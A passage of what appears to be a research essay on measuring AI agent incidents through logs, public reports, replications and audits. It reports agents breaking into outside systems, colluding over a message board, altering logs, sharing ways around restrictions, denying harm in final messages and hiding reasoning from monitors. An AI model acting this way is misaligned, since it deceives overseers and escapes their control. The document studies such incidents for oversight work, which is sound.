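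### Reading flagged and unflagged runs

The researchers can avoid most of this problem by having people read the flagged runs. If reviewers read all 1,080 and judge them correctly, they find the 80 real incidents and discard the false alarms, so the specificity no longer affects the count. Reviewers could instead read a random quarter of the flagged runs, find about 20 incidents and multiply by four to estimate the total.

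Researchers also have to read a random sample of the runs the detector did not flag to learn what it missed. If the 998,920 unflagged runs contain 20 incidents, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain none. By the rule of three, finding none still allows for up to about 300 missed incidents. If reviewers have confirmed all 80 flagged incidents, the total is between 80 and about 380. This range is wide, but it includes the true total of 100 and doesn't depend on a guess about the detector's specificity.

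Researchers should find more of the missed incidents if they sample more heavily among runs that the detector almost flagged, though they then need to weight those runs properly. They can also plant invented incidents in a copy of the logs. If the detector finds 160 out of 200, its sensitivity is about 80%, give or take six percentage points, and the 80 confirmed incidents imply a total of about 100. Real incidents may be harder to recognise than invented ones, in which case the true total would be higher.

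Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly accept 2% of the 1,000 false alarms, they add 20 incidents to the count. They may also get used to dismissing flags, since more than nine in ten are false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments, the tasks on which Anthropic trains its models, as false positives. The flaws stayed in place longer as a result. A second reviewer could recheck a random sample of dismissed flags to measure how often reviewers dismiss real incidents.

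### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident helps show what outsiders can do with a company's logs, because the investigators measured how much was missing from them. The investigators were Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August 2026. The agents were taking a test, but Hugging Face's systems were real, and a study of agents at work could face the same problems with its records.

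OpenAI set the scope and chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they collaborated. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

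For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for keywords connected with known steps of the attack, which works well for documenting those steps but may miss others. The investigators checked the transcripts against a separate copy of the message board. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of these messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only 3 of the 15 to an agent.

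Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate. OpenAI later traced 6 of the same 15, then repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators had already warned in their draft that they could be missing important events.

For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for every agent that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators drew another 100 messages. This time they found the exact action behind 93, linked 6 more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps or ended early.

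Other field studies could use this check wherever two systems record the same events. For example, a company's email server keeps its own record of what an agent sent, so researchers can draw emails at random and look for the runs that produced them. The check covers only what the second system records, so a sample of messages would miss an agent that read the message board without posting or communicated somewhere else.

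Agents had also altered some of the records, although the successful alterations that the investigators found were all small and obvious. METR has since argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. For a field study, this means storing a copy of the logs where the agents cannot change it, ideally starting before the study begins.

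The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and the AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so their summaries may be too charitable to it.

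Some of Wijk and colleagues' searches returned few enough results for people to check. In a search for agents that had considered alerting a human, the classifier returned ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine. None of those agents alerted anyone. The researchers could discard the false hits, but they had no good estimate of how many genuine cases the classifier had missed.

Critics objected to the narrow scope and to OpenAI's influence over the result, since the company could redact any non-public information and future access again depended on its goodwill. The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so they could not test how it would have behaved in other circumstances. Some critics were most troubled by the use of GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst, because it made up the other 5% or so of the agents, and a model willing to collude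 with other agents might also cover for them.

The investigators had disclosed most of these limits themselves. They acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have misled them, though they noticed no specific case of it lying. They replied that a similar investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI help, and that the causes of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI had also twice invited them back and given them more data. They admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from seeking outside investigations had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

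The critics are right that the investigation can't show why the agents behaved as they did or how common such behaviour is. But the evidence that the behaviour occurred is strong, because the board and the transcripts support each other. Having a different model reanalyse a random sample of the transcripts would have partly answered the objection about collusion, at modest cost.

### When companies search their old logs

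OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records two days later. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests and found three incidents within a day. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A study that relied on victims' reports would have missed both cases.

The search had also missed a batch of runs with internet access, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is conducting its own investigation. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January. In July, Anthropic had dated its earliest incidents to April.

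Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of the search's sensitivity. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find four out of four about 5% of the time (0.47^4). Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the search, so they were not a blind test. Because the first scan checked only for internet access, it would miss an agent that deleted a backup on an isolated machine.

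The incident rates from the two searches also aren't comparable. The first search found 3 incidents in 141,006 runs, and the second found 4 in 481 million transcripts. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, probably because most of the added transcripts came from work in which such an incident was very unlikely. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which the agent could reach the internet.

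OpenAI re-examined the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident and found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during the run. This is better evidence of a trend than a comparison of old and new alerts, because OpenAI examined the old records with its current monitors. It had used lessons from the incident to make those monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

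OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If that system benefited from the same hindsight, the estimate is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar incident. Detection was not the only weakness. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. Researchers who search old logs should therefore also ask staff what they remember.

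In August, Fortune (2026) reported that a Meta model had behaved similarly during security testing. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a surge in summer 2026, partly because one company's announcement had prompted others to look. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the date each incident happened instead. They also need to record how thoroughly each company was searching at the time. Anthropic, for example, generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts before July and has monitored far more since.

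### When staff and agents know that someone is watching

Observation can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In hospitals, electronic counters on soap and gel dispensers have shown that staff clean their hands much more often when an auditor is in sight. Employees who know about a study may supervise their agents more closely, but they may also move embarrassing or risky jobs to personal accounts that the company does not log, which would lower the recorded incident rate without making anything safer.

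If a study includes runs from after the announcement, the earlier runs provide a baseline. If incidents drop sharply in the first week and return to their old level within two months, the drop was probably a reaction to the study. If they stay low, the researchers have to check whether the agents' workload has fallen too, which could mean employees have moved some tasks elsewhere.

An agent can't react to a study that begins after its run has finished, but it may react to other observers that it knows about or imagines. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 about its actions, the model was more willing to admit possible harm after being told that no outside observer would see the answers. The agents in the Hugging Face incident reasoned at length about what an automated scorer would check, but only rarely about avoiding detection by people. Researchers should therefore avoid mentioning the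 study in an agent's instructions, since this could change its behavior.

Monitoring that intervenes also changes what the logs contain. Anthropic's new classifier for its hacking tests blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A deployer that adopted something similar would log fewer completed incidents and more blocked attempts. Unless researchers count the two separately, they may conclude that the agents have stopped trying.

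The slowest effect comes from training. If a developer penalises a model for reasoning that monitors flag, the model may learn to omit that reasoning and still misbehave. For this reason, Anthropic tries not to train on its models' written reasoning, but in spring 2026 it discovered that a fraction of training runs had accidentally done so. Suppose the next model in the imagined study still causes 100 incidents a month but reveals less in its written reasoning, so the detector's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. Confirmed incidents would fall from 80 to 40 a month even though the model behaved no better, and researchers would notice the loss of sensitivity only if they measured it again for the new model.

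## What can be learned from publicly reported incidents

Researchers who can't get into a company can still count the incidents that become public, but that count also depends on how many incidents users notice and post about, and how many of those posts the researchers find. Suppose the agents in the imagined study cause 100 incidents a month, as before. Users notice 50 and post about 5, and a researcher finds 2 of those. If the researcher finds 8 in a later month, they can't tell without the logs whether the agents are causing four times as many incidents, or whether users have become twice as willing to post and a better search has doubled the share of posts found.

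An incident has to happen, someone has to notice it, someone has to make it public, and a collector has to find and accept it. The expected number of records is therefore a product:

records = runs × incident rate × share noticed × share made public × share collected

Doubling any one of these doubles the count, and the count alone can't show which of them changed.

### From incident to record

Whether users notice an incident depends partly on whether the agent discloses it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents and ran current models on them. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136 harmful runs (57%) and 18 of GPT-5.6-luna's 49 (37%). Users who read only that message would not learn of the harm in those runs. A model that discloses harm will therefore attract more reports than an equally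 harmful one that doesn't.

Companies that notice an incident may wait before disclosing it. Import AI (2026) describes OpenAI agents that were only permitted to read websites but found a way to write to an obscure German wiki. They used it to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. The researchers who uncovered this activity dated it to mid-June 2026 and found that it fell sharply a day after OpenAI learned of it. OpenAI acknowledged the incident after the researchers had described it, and said it was working on a framework for when and how to share such cases.

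The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident of its own much more quickly. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, and the institute published an account on August 4. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents were being tested rather than doing ordinary work, but the account gives the total number of runs, a denominator that public reports rarely include.

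AI laboratories may hold far more cases than have been made public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a September report by Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many of these may prove harmless, but publishing even a small fraction of them would add more cases than most existing collections contain.

Collectors also differ in what they accept. The AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of AI harm and relies heavily on news reports, added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The Loss of Control Observatory, which searches posts on X for misbehaving AI systems, recorded 306 incidents in July alone (IT之家, 2026, *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%*). The OECD's monitor groups news articles by event and held about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September. Dates can also mislead, because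 some events in the AI Incident Database surfaced late or were processed long after they were first reported (Atherton, 2025).

Incident collections sometimes record each other as incidents. In March 2026 the OECD's monitor filed press coverage of a study of nearly 700 incidents as an incident (OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026)). In August it did the same with the observatory's monthly figures (OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026)). Hundreds of separate events were thus reduced to two records of news about statistics.

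### Warnings without rates in medicine and aviation

Drug regulators have worked with such reports for decades. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Doctors, and now patients, can report any reaction they suspect a drug caused, without proof. A cluster of similar reports can alert the regulator to a harm too rare to show up in the drug's trials.

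The reports don't show how often drug reactions occur, because most reactions never reach the regulator. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of underreporting and found that typically 94% of reactions went unreported. If the reported share were always 6%, researchers could estimate the total by multiplying the number of reports by about 17. But the share varies from drug to drug and year to year, and tends to rise when a drug is new or in the news.

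Regulators can partly correct for differences in the number of users by comparing the mix of reports about each agent. Suppose that 30 of 100 reports about one coding agent concern deleted files, compared with 50 of 500 reports about all other agents. The shares are 30% and 10%, so the proportional reporting ratio is 3. Having more users would increase all kinds of reports about the first agent proportionally, which would leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio can still mislead, for example if one famous deletion prompts that agent's users to report their own. Regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate.

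NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it confidential reports, including reports of their own mistakes. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. NASA merges several reports of one event into one incident and warns that the reports can't show the total frequency of events or a stable trend (Kumar, HN and colleagues, *The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026), so the count is at best a minimum.

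A programmer whose agent has deleted a client's database may get attention and sympathy by posting about it, but may also break a confidentiality agreement or annoy an employer. For this reason, public reports about agents probably underrepresent company work, and especially the most embarrassing failures.

### How a search of X produced 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, built the observatory's method. They cite the Yellow Card scheme as a precedent for learning from reports that nobody can fully verify one by one. Their study covers October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026, and works in four steps:

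1. A keyword search collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word connected with scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and had an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep anything doubtful, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Of these posts, 895 scored at least 5.
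4. Software and a final review merged posts about the same event and left 698 incidents.

A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot with clear evidence of misalignment or concealment, and an innocent explanation must be less plausible. The evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. Because either misalignment or concealment is enough, many of the 698 incidents are not scheming in the strict sense, which requires both. For example, an agent that openly ignores an order to stop deleting emails qualifies even though it hides nothing.

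The number of incidents depends heavily on the scoring threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left only 182. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9.

To check the scoring, two experts and nine models rated the same 52 posts. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Opus 4.6 agreed well with the experts' consensus, scoring 0.77. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the test can't measure how often Opus accepts an ordinary post by mistake. If it did so for 1 post in 500, about 370 of the 895 reports would be false.

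Merging posts about the same incident worked well for the biggest stories but seems to have failed in a few smaller cases. The 112 posts about an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails became a single record. However, the final review counted five posts about the coding product Replit as five incidents, although two were later reports of events already on the list and one was a round-up of several agents' failures. Another of the five, from October, describes the loss of a live database with more than 1,200 executives' records during a freeze on changes. This matches a deletion that Kumar and colleagues date to July 2025, three months before the study began. Such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that the monthly figures count posts by when they appeared, which can be months after the event.

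### Did agents misbehave more, or did people post more?

The study found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. Statistical tests on the daily counts show that this increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Incidents therefore grew much faster than the discussion around them.

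This comparison rules out the explanation that incident reports grew only in step with all posts about AI. It doesn't rule out growth in the use of agents. Most posts about AI don't come from people who have just given an agent access to their files, so agent use could triple while posts about AI grew only 1.7-fold. If the share of incidents that users posted with a usable screenshot also rose from 1% to 1.63%, the number of reported incidents would rise 4.9-fold (3 × 1.63) even if agents misbehaved at the same rate per use.

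Those figures are invented, but large changes in use did happen. OpenClaw came out only in November 2025, and Anthropic's autonomy study found that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Publicity may have mattered too. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged the 112 posts about the deleted emails, but they had no way to remove separate incidents that other users might have posted only because they had seen that story. They acknowledge that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the increase.

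Later figures are a further reason for caution. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026, about half as many as in the study's final month, and 306 in July. Agent use presumably didn't halve during the spring. Part of the July increase may be due to publicity about the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reports that the observatory's researchers call the figures a partial picture because they depend on posts on X.

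The existing data would allow a better comparison, because the same search also collected screenshots of agents making ordinary mistakes, which the scoring then rejected. If those posts also rose almost fivefold, wider use and more posting would probably explain both increases. If they rose only 1.7-fold, the case for a real change in behaviour would be much stronger, although users might still have become more alert to scheming in particular. Epidemiologists call this a negative control, meaning an outcome that shares the suspected bias but shouldn't respond to the cause they are studying.

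### Why the registry's 24% is not a failure rate

The Agent Incident Registry draws on many sources beyond X, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and gathered 602 candidate incidents disclosed between 2022 and September 5, 2026. They proposed links between candidates that shared an identifier, source or quotation, matched on vendor and date, or had similar titles, and one person reviewed every link. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

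Kumar and colleagues count several reports of one event as one record, and they do the same for a malware campaign with thousands of victims. They count a flaw disclosed by a researcher and a later attack that exploits it separately only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about harm. Each record also needs a source that they could open and a quotation that supports the claim. They set aside 52 leads that did not meet this requirement.

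The registry counts harm as realised only if a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. A researcher's demonstration that an email could make an assistant leak data does not count. A generative AI system itself took the action in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm.

The 24% is a share of published records. The registry omits agents that work without trouble and safeguards that stop mistakes without anyone reporting it. If security researchers published another 100 flaws that had harmed nobody, the share would fall to 19% without any agent becoming safer. The share also depends on who publishes. It would be 31% without the records from one security research website, and 40% without those from the ten largest sources.

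The same problem affects the registry's figures on autonomy, which seem to show that more independent agents do more harm. The share of records with realised harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for systems that needed human approval for important actions, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The table below separates the records by how they became public. "Real events" are attacks or attempted attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker. The rest are research demonstrations and flaws that researchers or vendors disclosed.

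| Autonomy | Realised harm, all records | Records that are real events | Realised harm in real events | Realised harm in research and disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Human approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 52 of 169 (31%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 33 of 59 (56%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

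Most real events in the registry involved harm, whatever the agent's autonomy, and almost none of the research did. The share of records with harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents, mainly because the share of real events rises from 8% to 56%. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares with harm for the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of routes to publication. Most of the pattern disappeared, with shares of 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, although the figure for human approval depends on very few real events.

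The registry can't show whether autonomy is harmful or harmless, because it doesn't include the runs in which nothing happened. Harm also partly determines how an event becomes public. People hear about a deleted database, for example, because somebody lost data. If fully autonomous agents do cause more harm, more of their records will be real events, and holding the share of real events constant will hide some of the effect.

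### Rebuilding reported incidents

Public reports can also be wrong about what happened or why. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports against the most detailed sources they could open. They corrected 76, usually for a number, date or model name. They could not confirm 7, and found 2 that their sources contradicted. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

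The ROGUE-AI system tests whether the cause given in an incident report can produce the harm. AI agents rebuild the incident offline in two versions that differ only in that cause. In the Replit case, the reported cause was a database shared between development work and the live site. In the first version, the project's tests use the shared database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes the live records. In the second, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of their runs on the first version and in none of 15 runs on the second.

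ROGUE-AI built 108 such replications from 96 incidents and ran five current models three times on each version. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause present and in at most 1% of runs without it. When none of the five models did harm in a replication, Wang and colleagues tested it on weaker models or revised it.

| Outcome | Replications |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five current models did harm | 57 |
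| Only older or weaker models did harm | 23 |
| A model did harm after revisions | 16 |
| No model did harm | 12 |

The first three rows total 96 of 108, which is the headline figure of 89%. This measure is generous because one harmful run by any model is enough. With current models and no revisions, the figure is 53%, and the difference between the two versions was statistically significant in only 32 replications. The revisions weren't arbitrary, though, since Wang and colleagues gave the agent more turns, restored a detail of the original product or removed something the report had never mentioned, and made the same change to the version without the suspected cause.

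The 23 replications in the second row, including one of a mistaken $441,000 transfer from a digital wallet, mostly involve mistakes that current models no longer seem to make. Of the 12 replications that failed completely, seven concerned destructive commands or cloud systems, and the reports of those incidents gave the harmful command but little of what led up to it. Three needed the agent to do something that nothing in its task encouraged, such as reaching a machine outside a test. The last two were attacks through injected instructions, which Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised and refused.

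A failed replication doesn't prove a report false, because even in a faithful replication, 15 harmless runs are compatible with harm in up to about 20% of runs. A successful replication shows only that the incident could have happened as described. Results also depend on the details of the rebuild. When another model independently rebuilt 11 of the incidents, only 6 had the same outcome, harm or no harm, in both versions. When Wang and colleagues ran ten of the replications in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each product did harm in only one of the ten. In the Replit case, both asked for permission first.

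### Estimating what two lists have missed

If two collections overlap, researchers can try to estimate how many incidents both have missed. The method is capture-recapture, the same one that can estimate how many agents are missing from a company's lists. If one collection has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 20 appear in both, they contain 90 different incidents between them, and the estimated total is 150:

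60 × 50 / 20 = 150

About 60 incidents would then be on neither list. Chance alone gives the total a standard 95% range of about 110 to 185. Matching errors can also change the estimated total, which rises to 200 if researchers fail to recognise 5 of the 20 shared incidents because the reports describe them differently.

Copying between the lists lowers the estimate even when no new incidents have been found. Suppose the second collection's editors read the first and copy 20 incidents that they had missed. Their list now has 70 entries, 40 of them shared, and the estimate falls to 105 (60 × 70 / 40). If they copy everything, it falls to 90, the number of distinct incidents already listed, which would suggest that none are missing.

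Two collections can overlap even if neither copies the other, because editors who read the same news sites will find the same famous cases. The Replit deletion appears in the scheming study, the registry, ROGUE-AI and *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 52 incidents. Collections that specialise in different kinds of sources can instead overlap too little. METR's 44 incidents come mainly from laboratories' own tests and reports, so they probably share few cases with a list of posts on X, and the small overlap would make the estimated total too high. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of these dependencies, but they still have to make an assumption about incidents that appear on none of the lists.

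Incidents that nobody could report are a harder problem because they can't appear on either public list. If, besides the 150, another 850 happened in companies whose staff never noticed them or weren't allowed to discuss them, the overlap would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 150 when the true number was 1,000. At best, the method estimates how many incidents the collectors could have found. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their own duplicates, which can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed.

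### Uses that don't need a rate

A single well-documented case can prove that a behaviour occurs. In the highest-scoring incident in the scheming study, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular open-source software package. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The case is convincing because both sides supplied evidence. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no explicit request for such a post.

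Many posts offer only a screenshot as evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that the most harmful cases they found, such as deleted databases, could have happened because the agent misunderstood its instructions rather than because it had a hidden goal. They also found no examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. This is only weak evidence that sandbagging is rare, since a user at work would have no obvious way to notice it.

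Researchers can also use incident reports to design experiments. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues recreated, agents often seemed to do harm because they hadn't recognised an ordinary hazard. To test this, the researchers added a warning to each tool's output, naming the hazard and its consequence. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 of 40 runs on the replications that had most often gone wrong. With a neutral note of the same length, the five models still did harm in 83% to 98% of runs.

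Another experiment tested the first step of the Hugging Face incident in the same way. Thirty-five agents received a task that was impossible without a key they didn't have. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 posted requests for the key. When the file listed a read-only copy of the board instead, no agent posted, although the original board was still running. This showed that one line in a file was enough to start such coordination, whereas the original reports could show only that agents had coordinated through a board.

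Finally, incident reports can reveal failures that laboratory tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every test case contains instructions planted by an attacker, whereas 92 of the registry's records are failures without any attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. ROGUE-AI's catalogue shows a similar difference between real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. Of the 72 incidents that did harm in real use, 62 had no attacker and only 2 involved injected instructions, but injected instructions accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products. The registry and the catalogue share many sources, so they don't fully corroborate each other, and neither shows how often either kind of failure happens. Still, they are a good reason for test designers to include more ordinary requests,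 such as tidying a folder that happens to contain the only copy of a password.

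## What on-site observation and security audits add

Company logs and public reports leave out much of how people and agents work together. A log may show that a programmer at the software company approved an agent's change after four seconds, but not that the whole team approves changes this way before lunch. Researchers who visit can watch the programmers work. They can also inspect the safeguards, for example by checking that every code repository has the approval rule switched on, or test the rule by having an agent propose a harmful change in a copy of the system and seeing whether anyone stops it.

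Of watching, inspection and testing, only watching is purely observational. Inspection can reveal a weak safeguard, such as a backup that nobody has ever tried to restore, before anything has gone wrong. Testing shows how a safeguard performs in a situation that might not arise in years of ordinary work.

On-site visits, inspections and security tests can all change what they measure. Programmers may read more carefully with a visitor beside them, and managers may correct settings the week before an inspection. Tests add staged attacks to the logs. Many of the alerts about OpenAI's own coding agents came from internal attack exercises, so researchers need to know when such exercises took place.

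### How airlines watch ordinary flights

In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots used their teamwork training on ordinary flights. It already had examiners who assessed crews in the air, but managers thought these checks revealed gaps in skill better than everyday habits. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, recount that Delta and the University of Texas instead sent observers on more than 450 scheduled flights within three months. This developed into the Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA. The US aviation regulator describes the procedure in the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006):

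1. Management and the pilots' association jointly sponsor the audit. They write to every pilot at least a month ahead, promising confidentiality and no punishment.
2. The airline chooses observers whom both sides trust, mostly its own pilots. They practise with the observation form on scripted cases or videos, and discuss their first one or two flights with trainers.
3. The airline divides the observations among its fleets in proportion to their daily departures, with at least 50 per fleet.
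4. The observer asks the crew for permission. If they decline, the observer takes another flight and asks no questions.
5. During the flight, the observer interrupts only if safety is in serious and immediate danger.
6. The observer fills in the form and writes an account of the flight, without names, dates or flight numbers.
7. A small group of airline staff and pilots' representatives checks the entries against written procedures. If an observer has recorded a missed callout that no procedure requires, the group deletes the error.
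8. The airline reports the results to its pilots, sets targets for improvement and repeats the audit about three years later.

The form covers threats, errors and "undesired aircraft states". A threat comes from outside the crew, such as a storm or a dispatcher's mistake. An undesired state is a dangerous situation that the crew's actions have produced, such as an unstable approach to the runway. The observer also records how the crew dealt with each problem. Because observers cover whole flights, including the majority that go well, researchers can use LOSA data to calculate how often problems occur, which they can't do from voluntary reports alone.

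The promises to pilots are meant to prevent what the FAA calls "angel" performance. The LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation that helps airlines run audits, refuses to work without an agreement signed by management and the pilots' association. By 2003 it knew of no pilot disciplined for anything observers saw on more than 2,200 flights. Klinect and colleagues add that crews rarely decline to be observed, and that an audit should stop if many do. This is good evidence that pilots tolerated the observers, but it can't show that they flew exactly as they would have unobserved.

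Fifty flights also give only a rough estimate. If 8 of 50 have an unstable approach, the observed rate is 16%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 29%. The FAA gives an example in which the rate falls from 16% to 12% between two audits, and the airline concludes that its changes worked. Even with 300 flights in each audit, chance could easily produce a fall of that size.

### Which features would work for agents

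The form would need new categories, but the idea transfers well. An FAA-sponsored project has already extended LOSA to aircraft maintenance and ramp work. In the tidying job, the threat is that the only copy of the credentials looks like an old backup. The agent's error is to delete it without checking, which leaves a live system with no copy of its credentials. If the programmer notices and restores the file, an observer would record both the error and the recovery, which a search for lasting damage would miss.

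Consent and protection from punishment should cover the employee who supervises the agent, since an observer will see every careless approval. The group that checks the entries would be especially useful, because staff who know the company's rules can often say whether the agent had permission. LOSA's anonymity would need some adjustment, because researchers couldn't match an observation to its transcript without a date or run number. A trusted third party could hold a code that links the two.

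Agent audits differ from LOSA most in how often things go wrong. LOSA works with a few hundred flights because small errors are common. At the imagined rate of 10 incidents per 100,000 runs, 300 observed runs would have only a 3% chance of including an incident. Observers would learn more about common weaknesses, such as unclear instructions and approval requests that nobody reads. They would also need the transcripts, because an agent can make dozens of tool calls while an observer writes one sentence, and some agents run overnight with no user present.

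### Inspecting a sample of safeguards

Security auditors start by agreeing on which systems they will examine, against which requirements and over what period. In a SOC 2 audit, a common kind in the United States, accountants examine a company's controls (safeguards) over the systems that handle customers' data. The company's management defines the system and can leave out the controls of outside suppliers, which may include the provider of the agent's model. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

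Suppose the control is the software company's rule that a programmer must approve every change before it goes live. The auditor gets a list of all the changes agents made during the period, draws 25 and asks for evidence that someone approved each one. The list has to come from the live system, because a list from the approval software would omit the changes that bypassed approval.

A change without evidence of approval is an exception. A Type 2 report describes the tests and lists the exceptions, often with management's response. The auditor can still give a favourable overall opinion if the exceptions seem minor, so researchers should read the list as well as the opinion.

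If the auditor finds no exceptions among the 25 changes, the rule could still be failing for up to about 11% of changes, at 95% confidence. A record of approval shows that somebody clicked a button, but not that they read the change.

### Attacking a copy of the system

A penetration test can show whether the safeguard works against someone trying to defeat it. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM carried out in 2025 on companies' proprietary agent products. One product was an assistant that diagnosed bugs and proposed code changes. The testers received its code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and attacked a copy in an isolated environment to avoid disrupting real users.

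The testers also decided which attackers to consider. For the coding assistant, these were people who could only comment on a project and people who could edit its code. For the other product, a platform for building agents, they excluded users who simply built a malicious agent, since that would not reveal a flaw in the platform.

In both tests, the testers ran their own commands on the machines that hosted the agents. The coding assistant's developers had assumed that users who asked it for help consented to everything it then did, but the testers could give it instructions that those users would not see. An inspector with a checklist might have recorded human approval as a working safeguard.

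Eykholt and colleagues promptly reported the flaws to the people responsible. Their results are strong evidence that the flaws existed, but attacks on a copy can't show whether anyone had exploited the real product or how quickly its staff would have noticed.

### Who can authorise a test?

Before a penetration test, the client and the testers normally sign a document that lists the systems to be tested, the dates, the permitted methods, an emergency contact and the conditions under which the testers must stop. The person who signs needs the authority to do so. In 2019, Iowa's state courts hired two testers to try to break into courthouses. A county sheriff arrested them and disputed the state's right to authorise a break-in at the county's building. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

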